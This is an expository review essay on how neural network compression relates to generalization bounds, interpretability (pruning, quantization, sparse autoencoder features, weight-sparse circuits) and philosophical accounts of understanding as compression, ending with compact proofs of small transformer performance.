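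Lotfi and colleagues claim that compressible networks generalize, but not that all networks that generalize are compressible. They also acknowledge that their bounds tend to favour smaller image classifiers, although larger ones tend to generalize better. But Wilson points out that among networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, larger ones can be more compressible, and the bounds can then fall along with test error. Similarly, the codes for language models grow more slowly than the number of weights.

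### Rare failures and changed inputs

All these bounds limit an average over inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. These failures add at most 0.0001 percentage points to its average error, so a bound of 11.6%, or even 0.1%, can't rule them out. If people used the network 100 million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

Ruling out such a failure would require an error bound below one in a million. Under the zero-error formula, a network with a 1,000-bit code would have to make no mistakes on about 700 million training examples. An ordinary held-out test would require no mistakes on about three million examples.

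A short code doesn't make a rare failure much less likely. Suppose someone alters a digit classifier to answer "7" whenever 20 particular pixels form a chosen black-and-white pattern. If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the pattern appears about once in a million images. Describing the pattern takes 20 bits, and the rest of the rule might take another 30. For a network with a 1,000-bit code and 60,000 training examples, those 50 bits raise the limit on the gap between training and test error from 7.6 to 7.8 percentage points.

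The guarantee weakens quickly when the inputs change. If no input becomes more than five times as likely as it was in the training data, the error rate can rise at most fivefold, so an upper bound of 11.6% becomes 58%. The guarantee does not cover inputs that could never have appeared in the training data. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish failures on changed or deliberately misleading inputs from the kind of generalization their argument concerns.

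A preference for short codes can favour the wrong rule. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does, a network that detects grass makes no training errors, and it may well have a shorter code than one that recognizes cows. The grass detector would then have the better bound, but it would fail on a cow on a beach. Goldblum and colleagues cite a real example in which transformers learn such shortcuts for some problems with recursive structure and then generalize poorly.

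## Does compressing a network make it easier to interpret?

To find a rare failure or a shortcut such as the grass detector, people usually have to look inside the network. Compression might make this easier because a smaller network has fewer parts to study, or harder if the network has to pack several concepts into the same parts. In direct tests, ordinary pruning and rounding have not made networks easier to interpret. Training a network to use very few connections seems to help, but it can lengthen the weight code.

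### Units that match human concepts

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left and the network was as accurate as the original.

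They measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares what a unit responds to with labels that people have given to the pixels of test images. The labels cover colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks the parts of the images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. The unit counts as interpretable if, for at least one concept,

(pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked or labelled) > 0.05

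Frankle and Bau applied this test to 2,048 units near the output of three separately trained networks. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts both stayed level until about 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell gradually as accuracy fell. If every weight takes 5 bits, the sparse-code formula gives about 1.5 bits per original weight at 16.8%, so the code can shrink by 70% without changing either count.

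The threshold of 0.05 is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and people labelled 1,000 pixels "dog", an overlap of 96 pixels is enough. The number of interpretable units stayed steady, but some units stopped being interpretable or changed concept. After Frankle and Bau pruned 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those, or only about 56% of the original group, matched the same concept as before. Retraining almost from the start may account for some of the change.

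Network dissection shows what activates a unit, but not how earlier layers produce the activation or how later layers use it. Pruning could therefore make the connections easier to trace without changing the number of interpretable units. Frankle and Bau tested only one architecture, and they removed individual weights rather than whole units.

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (Ghosh and Batmanghelich, 2023) examines which concepts best predict a pruned network's answers. For house sparrows, the top three concepts in the original bird classifier were a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown main colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. But the classifier's accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, so the change in concepts may reflect damage to the classifier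 rather than compression.

### Do a language model's features survive?

Single units in language models are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal signals as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. They call these entries features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and people usually train it on the uncompressed model. If they then compress the model, the labels may no longer describe what the features respond to.

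Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of the language model Gemma-2-2B, kept its dictionary of SAE features fixed, and correlated each feature's activations in the original and rounded models on the same text. In the table, a feature is surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, damaged if it is below 0.5, and degraded if it is in between.

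| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Rounding to 7 bits improved perplexity, although it degraded nearly a fifth of the features. Rounding to 6 bits degraded almost half of them but raised the loss by only about 0.06 bits per token. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, rounding to 6 bits even improved perplexity by 3.5%.

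These perplexities are weak evidence that the model was unharmed. The original model's perplexity was 459 with the short context and 46 with the longer one, so it was already predicting the test text badly. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, rounding to 6 bits raised perplexity by 14.7% and 62.4% of features survived, so perplexity did reflect some of the damage there. Lowering the cut-off for survival from 0.9 to 0.8 raises that 62.4% to 80.1%. Duan used plain rounding, and a method such as GPTQ might preserve more features at the same number of bits.

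Features with weak activations were the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. A simple explanation is that rounding adds noise, which matters more when the signal is weak. If the noise is independent of the signal and its variance is r times the signal's, the correlation is

1/√(1 + r)

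This falls below 0.9 once r exceeds about 0.23. Duan also pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights, which gave a perplexity close to that of 6-bit rounding. After pruning, 61% of features failed to survive, including nearly all of the 49% that had failed under rounding.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new dictionaries on pruned models and matched their features to those of the original models by direction. When the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitudes were removed from Gemma 3 1B, 76% of features in the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 15% in the most frequent fifth.

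Part of that difference may come from how the dictionaries were initialized. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds matched on only 1–4% of features, while dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models, which appear to share a seed, matched on 50–80%. A rare feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both dictionaries regardless of pruning. But Duan's fixed dictionary, which avoids this problem, also shows more damage to frequently active features, so the pattern is probably real.

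Borobia and colleagues also found that features that survived pruning mattered no more to the model's predictions than features that didn't. In the unpruned Gemma 3, removing one feature changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for survivors and 0.696 for the rest. This is weak evidence that the two groups matter equally, because the test replaced the model's signal with the dictionary's reconstruction, which missed about 37% of the signal's variance. That error alone may account for most of both figures.

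### Can people keep using the old dictionary?

A dictionary trained on the original model can still work well after the model is pruned, if the pruning method takes the inputs into account. Wanda, a common method, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original dictionaries performed only slightly worse on the pruned models than newly trained ones. Pruning the dictionary itself by 25% also gave results close to training a new one.

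Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why the pruning method matters. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the average squared change in its output is

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input. Suppose that changing the dictionary's input by some amount changes its reconstruction by at most L times that amount. Their theorem then limits the root-mean-square reconstruction error after pruning to the old error plus (1 + L)ε. Removing the smallest weights ignores x, so it can leave ε large. Wanda takes the size of each input into account but ignores correlations between inputs.

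Pruning a network can make its features less useful for changing its behaviour, even when reconstructions remain accurate. Removing half of Gemma-2-2B's weights by size had little effect on how well reconstructions in the middle layers preserved the model's predictions. That score fell from 0.989 to 0.964, where 1 is perfect. Another test measured whether removing chosen features removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. Its score fell from 0.30 to 0.13, compared with 0.24 under Wanda, another pruning method. Someone who checked only the reconstructions could therefore miss this loss.

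Tests with a fixed dictionary cannot show that compression improves interpretability, because they take the original model's features as the standard. Tests with a new dictionary could show this, but better reconstruction is not enough evidence. When Borobia and colleagues removed 60% of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda, the signals became simpler, and the variance that a new dictionary missed fell from 37% to 24%. But the model no longer worked, as its perplexity had risen from 64 to more than 110,000.

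People also call a model interpretable if it can explain its own answers in words. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantization reduced the faithfulness of such explanations by at most 3.9% on average. That result doesn't show whether anyone can understand the model's weights.

### Training with few connections

A network pruned after training learned its solution with all its connections available. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the connections during training. They trained small language models on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number they kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

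They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for a small circuit, a subset of the network's parts that can perform the task while every other part is frozen at its average value. The parts are nodes, such as neurons, and the nonzero weights between them are edges. When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on general Python code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

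One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow in full:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark.

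The two neurons and two attention channels in the circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the circuit's own 9. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without starting from the task.

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This seems better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure in the full model.

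Other circuits were harder to interpret. The six channels at the centre of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complex tasks, several nodes often represent a concept together and also have other functions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. The group has not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special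 models a downside that the group accepts in order to get clean circuits.

### A longer code with smaller circuits

The effect of model size separates interpretability from code length. When Gao and colleagues held the number of nonzero weights k fixed and increased the total number of weights N, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. But the positions of the nonzero weights then take more bits to list, roughly k log N. For a million nonzero weights with 5-bit values, the sparse-code formula gives:

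| Total weights | Bits per position | Whole code (million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 100 million | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| 1 billion | 11.4 | 16.4 |

Increasing N a hundredfold lengthens the code by about 70%. If the number of layers stays fixed, each layer also becomes about ten times as wide. The same million connections are then spread over ten times as many neurons, so each neuron has about a tenth as many connections. A person tracing the computation has fewer connections to follow at each step, although the list of positions is longer.

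Reducing k while N stays fixed also makes circuits smaller, but it shortens the code. With a billion weights in total, halving k to 500,000 gives a code of 8.7 million bits. A longer code can therefore accompany either larger or smaller circuits, depending on whether k or N changed. The number of connections per neuron seems to matter more than code length.

The comparison shows that a practical weight code can get longer while circuits shrink, but it doesn't show whether the shortest possible code also gets longer. The sparse-code formula gives only an upper bound, and another code might be shorter for the larger network. The two networks also compute different functions, since the larger one predicts source code better.

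### Are the circuits really there?

The search for a small circuit may find one that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

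A commenter on Drori's post suggests how this can happen. With many nodes to choose from, the search can remove a set whose effects cancel in the way needed to produce the wanted answer, so the remaining circuit performs the task partly because those nodes are gone.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should match the gender of the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model got 81% of the answers right, but many of the circuits failed on almost all of these sentences because they relied on a shortcut that works only when the genders differ.

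These results only partly apply to the original experiments. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also checked that disabling a circuit's nodes badly harms the full model's performance on the task. Drori blames the search method for these results, rather than sparse training. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is therefore less certain than the prediction about long lists, which held in the full model.

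### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They ask whether a short description can identify where a weight matters across all the kinds of text the model learned from. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. Another language model then writes up to 100 short programs meant to identify those places.

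To test a program, they restore the weight only where the program applies, and then only where it doesn't. The first step must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and the second no more than 25%. The program must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that pass only because they are broad. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the description "the current word is *import* or *from*" recovered the whole effect.

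The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For a robust pass, a weight's average score over ten fresh samples of text must reliably clear the threshold.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

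Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Of every 1,000 weights in the dense model, about 15 have a robust description and 985 don't. In the sparse model, about 980 of every 1,000 are zero and need no explanation, and about two of the other 20 have a robust description. The dense model therefore has more describable weights, but it also has over 50 times as many unexplained ones.

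The rates differ partly because removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The rates also change by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the order of the four models stays the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only weights in the layers that process each token separately. Their descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, so a network could remain hard to understand as a whole even if every weight passed.

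### Adding sparse connections after training

Most people want to understand models that already exist, and those are dense. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate signals between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They call the result preliminary.

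*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from model compression, approximating a trained model's weight matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On tasks with GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, circuits built from these units needed fewer edges than circuits from other methods that approximated the original model equally closely.

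The advantage disappeared when Yan and colleagues used an exact factorization with dense factors, so factorizing the matrix was not enough by itself. A compression technique can therefore help people trace a model's computation if it leaves each part with few connections. But the circuits belong to the approximation AB, so they explain the original model only to the extent that the two compute their answers the same way.

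## Why can a short description be hard to understand?

Sparse training can make a network easier to trace while lengthening the code for its weights. Conversely, a network can have a very short description from which a reader learns almost nothing about how it works. This problem has several causes, which are different enough that fixing one often does nothing about the others.

### A recipe does not describe its product

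Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. An engineer can also inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

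The code, the random seed and the training data together determine the weights, but a reader can't necessarily tell from them what the network learned. If the photographs of cows all show grass, someone could read the training code, look through every photograph, and still not know whether the network detects cows or grass. The requential codes for language models are also instructions for training a network, and Bob has to train the student to find out what it does.

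Lillicrap and Kording think that trained networks are hard to understand because their knowledge is incompressible. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go seems to need a vast number of rules, and any small set leaves out a lot that would improve play. Knowledge of everyday objects is full of arbitrary facts that no short rule generates. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them.

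This argument is plausible for photographs and text, but Go is a poor example. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, although the resulting models are large. With fixed random seeds, a short program would therefore generate all of AlphaZero's weights. AlphaZero's knowledge of Go is highly compressible but still hard to understand, because getting from the short program to the weights takes an enormous amount of computation.

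### Short rules that take long to run

Logical depth measures how much computation separates an object from its short descriptions. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines it using a general-purpose computer that runs a program of random bits. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. The object x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

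Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

With b = 20, this means that less than a millionth of the probability of x comes from programs that finish within t steps.

A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because a program can do little better than store them and copy them out. The second million digits of pi may be deep. A short program can compute the first two million digits and print the second half, but this takes far more steps than copying. Nobody has ruled out a short program that does it much faster.

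The rules of Conway's Game of Life are short, but their consequences can take many steps to work out. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a live cell with two live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still, blinking and steadily moving shapes. The only known way to get that number from the rules is to run the game.

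Finzi and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life to argue that an observer with limited computing can learn more structure than the rules contain. For example, a glider is a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can immediately predict that a lone glider will move 1,000 cells diagonally in 4,000 steps. The glider's motion follows from the rules, so the shortest complete description of the game leaves it out. A good explanation can be longer because it includes such facts, which save the reader from having to compute them.

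The long computation needed to train AlphaZero is only part of what makes it hard to understand. After training, anyone with the weights can run the network on a position in a fraction of a second, but the weights are still hard to interpret.

### Codes with no visible pattern

An efficient code removes any pattern that could be used to shorten its output further, so a well-compressed file looks random. A commenter on the forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* points out that shuffling such a file in a fixed order keeps all its information but makes it unreadable until someone reverses the shuffle.

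Cryptography provides the extreme case. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Suppose each input's yes-or-no label is the first bit of its encryption under AES, a standard cipher, with a 128-bit key. The cipher is public and a program for it takes at most a few kilobytes, so the whole rule has a tiny description. But someone who sees only labelled examples has no known way to predict the next label noticeably better than guessing. Testing every key at a trillion keys per second would take about 10^19 years.

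Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They take the program that gives data the shortest total code within a limited running time, and split that code into two parts. The length of the program is the structure that an observer with limited computing can find, which they call epiplexity. The expected number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which such an observer cannot distinguish from noise. Suppose a generator stretches a short random key into n bits, and no efficient test can tell these bits from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε. Then

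time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. If ε is tiny, the observer finds nearly n bits of noise and almost no structure, even though the key and the generator would reproduce everything.

The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns keys of growing length, so for a 128-bit key the evidence is that nobody has found a practical attack on AES. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that computes such a function, because gradient descent would have to find the rule from examples. Someone who built the network by hand could leave the key easy to read in the weights. The example still shows that a short description does not guarantee a pattern that people can find.

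### Numbers without their function

A code for a list of numbers can miss what the numbers do. Another commenter on the forum post gives the example of a 2 × 2 weight matrix with these entries:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.587785 | −0.809017 |
| 0.809017 | 0.587785 |

At 32 bits each, the four numbers take 128 bits. A file compressor might find some repeated digits. The matrix rotates every point by 54 degrees. (The comment gives the angle as 36 degrees, but the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809.) A reader who already knows that the matrix is a rotation needs only the angle, which takes 9 bits in whole degrees. The angle also makes it easy to see that applying the matrix 20 times makes three full turns and returns every point to where it started.

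A code for exact weights also includes information that has no effect on the network's output. For example, if a layer has 1,000 hidden units, reordering them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. There are 1,000! possible orders, so a code that preserves the order uses about 8,530 bits to record it.

### Short compared with what?

A code that is short for a network can still be far too long for a person to understand. At one bit per weight, a network with a billion weights takes 125 megabytes, or about 42,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi that people store about 1.5 megabytes of information when they learn a language. The network's code is about 80 times that size.

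A code short enough to fit on one page may still be hard to understand. The 3,000-bit code for an MNIST network would fill an eighth of a page, but it is a list of coordinates along random directions, and nobody could tell from it how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that people value a few clear principles partly for social reasons. Experts must be able to show others that they understand a subject, and teachers must be able to pass that understanding on. Training a network only for accurate predictions imposes neither requirement, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to produce models that predict well but are too complex to communicate.

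### Is understanding a kind of compression?

Some philosophers and computer scientists nevertheless identify understanding with compression. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorized a long logic proof word for word and would have been lost after forgetting a single step, whereas an experienced logician can rebuild the proof from the rules and the main idea.

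The forum post credits a user called jake_mendel with the objection that nobody thinks a ZIP file explains a network, even though ZIP can compress its weights. The post overestimates how much ZIP saves on weights, but the objection holds even if the savings are small, because a shorter file doesn't help anyone understand the network.

Wilkenfeld's definition can exclude the ZIP file, because it covers only representations that people can use in their own thinking. Nobody can unpack a ZIP file in their head, and Wilkenfeld says that knowing which button launches a program is hardly understanding. This answers the objection, but it means that a bit count alone can't measure understanding. In response to a similar worry, Wilkenfeld says that usefulness isn't all that matters, because understanding also depends on how much a person can generate from how little, which seems right about the memorized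 proof.

Wilkenfeld accepts an odder consequence of the definition. Suppose 22 noisy measurements roughly follow a quadratic curve. Someone who wants to understand only those measurements gains more understanding from a tenth-degree polynomial that fits them closely than from the quadratic with a list of errors. The quadratic is better only for someone who also cares about new measurements.

Queloz and Beckmann reject the idea that compression and understanding are identical, and argue instead that understanding makes compression possible. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by inventing abbreviations for recurring terms. Both would have found real patterns, Kepler in the planets' motion and the stenographer in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann answer the ZIP objection by saying that a file compressor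 also finds patterns, but shallow ones. This fits the finding that lossless coding shortens random numbers nearly as much as trained weights.

A notation from logic is a harder test. The Sheffer stroke, A↑B, means "not both A and B". It can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if", and in 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom written with it is enough for propositional logic. But "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and Queloz and Beckmann's version of "A if and only if B" has 11 strokes. There is a version with five,

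(A↑B)↑((A↑A)↑(B↑B))

but it's hardly easier to read. Wilkenfeld's answer is that most people could only memorize such a system. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the system is a false economy under the two-part code, since a smaller vocabulary makes every ordinary formula longer.

Queloz and Beckmann's answer works for the Sheffer stroke but not for AlphaZero, whose weights have a short code overall. Neither part of a two-part code measures how long decoding takes. Queloz and Beckmann also say that people need models they can manipulate in thought, but this is a separate requirement that code length doesn't measure.

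Interpretability research on the link between compression and understanding distinguishes several kinds of simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the number of things an explanation refers to, its description length given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Replacing the usual logical connectives with the Sheffer stroke leaves fewer connectives but makes formulas longer, and "a rotation by 54 degrees" is a short description only for someone whose background theory includes rotations.

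### Does understanding require access to parts?

The forum post proposes combining compression with local access. A person who understands a network should be able to answer a question about one part of it without unpacking the whole description. An ordinary ZIP file doesn't allow this, because much of it consists of references to earlier text.

The post warns that short codes and local access may fundamentally conflict, and cites locally decodable codes as evidence. These error-correcting codes let a reader recover any bit of the message, with good probability, by checking only a few positions, even if a fixed fraction of the encoded text is wrong.

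The Hadamard code lets a reader recover any single bit of a message by reading two entries, even if some entries are wrong. For every subset of the message bits, the code records whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s. To recover the seventh bit, a reader picks a random subset and checks its entry, then checks the entry for the same subset with the seventh bit added if it was absent or removed if it was present. The two entries differ exactly when the seventh bit is 1. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the answer is right at least 90% of the time. But a message of k bits has 2^k subsets, so a 100-bit message needs about 10^30 entries.

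*Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument* proves that exponential length is unavoidable with two reads. For three or more reads, Grigorescu, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Relaxed vs. Full Local Decodability with Few Queries* that codes of less than exponential length exist. The best proven lower limit for three reads is only about k³. A comment on the forum post wrongly extends the exponential limit to three reads. It seems to confuse these codes with locally correctable codes, which must recover any bit of the encoded text as well as the message. Kothari and Manohar (2023) proved the exponential limit for a large class of locally correctable codes in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes*.

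These limits don't apply to a description stored without errors. The sender can then store the message as it is, and a reader can recover any bit by reading only that bit. The extra length comes from spreading each bit over many places so that errors can't destroy it.

A compressed file can still allow local access when there are no errors to correct. Suppose a file of a million bits consists of 10-bit blocks, and only 64 different blocks occur. The sender can store a table of the 64 blocks in 640 bits and replace each block in the file with a 6-bit row number. The file shrinks to about 600,000 bits, and a reader can recover any original bit by reading one row number and one table entry.

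Chandar, Tchamkerten and Vatedka (2026) use shared tables like this to prove a much stronger result in *Compression of Sources with Memory and Private Random Access*. For a broad class of data sources, they get arbitrarily close to the best possible compression while keeping each symbol separately readable, and the bits read to recover one symbol reveal nothing about the others. *Local Decoding in Distributed Compression* (2022) describes methods without this privacy guarantee that compress any sequence to its empirical entropy, which depends on how often each symbol occurs, and decode any symbol in constant time on a standard model of a computer.

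Being able to look up individual weights isn't enough to understand a network. An uncompressed weight file already allows this. People usually want to know about the network's behaviour, such as whether an image classifier relies on grass, and the answer may depend on thousands of weights at once.

### Parts that fit together

Another commenter on the post asks why the parts of an explanation should match positions in a file. The commenter suggests a compositional description instead, made of parts with simple connections, so that a person can reason about one part without unpacking the others. In philosophy, *Compressing Graphs* similarly models what a person understands as a graph of connected parts that they can compress. The circuit for closing quotation marks in a sparse language model is a good example of compositional structure, because one can state each neuron's role in a single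 sentence.

This seems the better proposal, but a system may not have suitable parts. Bennett gives an example with a meaningful string x, an equally long string of coin tosses r, and a third string y that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Each of r and y looks like noise on its own, but anyone who has both can recover x immediately. If a network stored information this way, studying its parts separately would reveal none of it.

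Simple parts can behave in complicated ways when combined. A forum commenter points out that one can join two differential equations by adding a term that links them, but can't get the behaviour of the joint system by combining their separate behaviours. For example, two bodies that attract each other by gravity follow simple curves. With a third body, the equations are almost as short, but in general one has to calculate the motion step by step.

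Physicists can often avoid such calculations for a gas by using a few quantities, like temperature and pressure, instead of tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this approach will work for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique. For artificial networks, they leave open whether someone will find an intermediate language between the training code and the weights. They suggest that a useful one would let programmers write a strong image classifier or Go player without training it.

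## How is the length of an explanation measured?

A network's weights determine its answer to every input, but someone who has the weights must still run the network to learn those answers. The researcher Jason Gross proposes to count that work, measuring an explanation's length by the amount of description or computation needed to establish what a network does across its inputs, given an account of how it works. In Gross's view, the uncompressed explanation is the complete record of running the network on every input, and someone who understands the network can establish what it does with a much shorter record.

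### Proving what a small network does

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to 151 small transformers that they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 weights: 2,048 to represent the 64 possible numbers, 128 for the four positions, 4,096 in a single attention head, and 2,048 to give each possible answer a score. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 266,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes. But there are 64^4 inputs, nearly 17 million, and by the paper's estimate it takes about 2^47 operations to check them all. (That is 8 million operations per input, which seems high for such a small network, but even a hundredfold error would hardly affect the comparisons below.)

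A proof in this setting consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular network. The argument is short, so the number of operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof. With no calculation, the proof shows only that the accuracy is at least zero. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

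Knowing how the network works makes proofs of intermediate length possible. The attention head takes a weighted average of information from the four positions and copies it to the answer. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 20, almost all the weight goes to 40. Even in the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets just over half.

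The first shortcut works because the head computes an average. If the network outputs 40 for 5, 5, 40, 20 and for 12, 12, 40, 20, and for the few other sequences of this kind, then it must also output 40 for the mixture 5, 12, 40, 20. So the proof only needs to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such triples, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The accuracy it certifies is lower than the true accuracy because a mixture counts as correct only if the network passes the check on all the simpler sequences.

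Sub-cubic proofs never involve three numbers at once. If a number is well below the largest, it gets so little attention that one can replace it with the worst number in that range and check only pairs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Its last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof's account of the network's structure is right.

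| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, terms minimized separately | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

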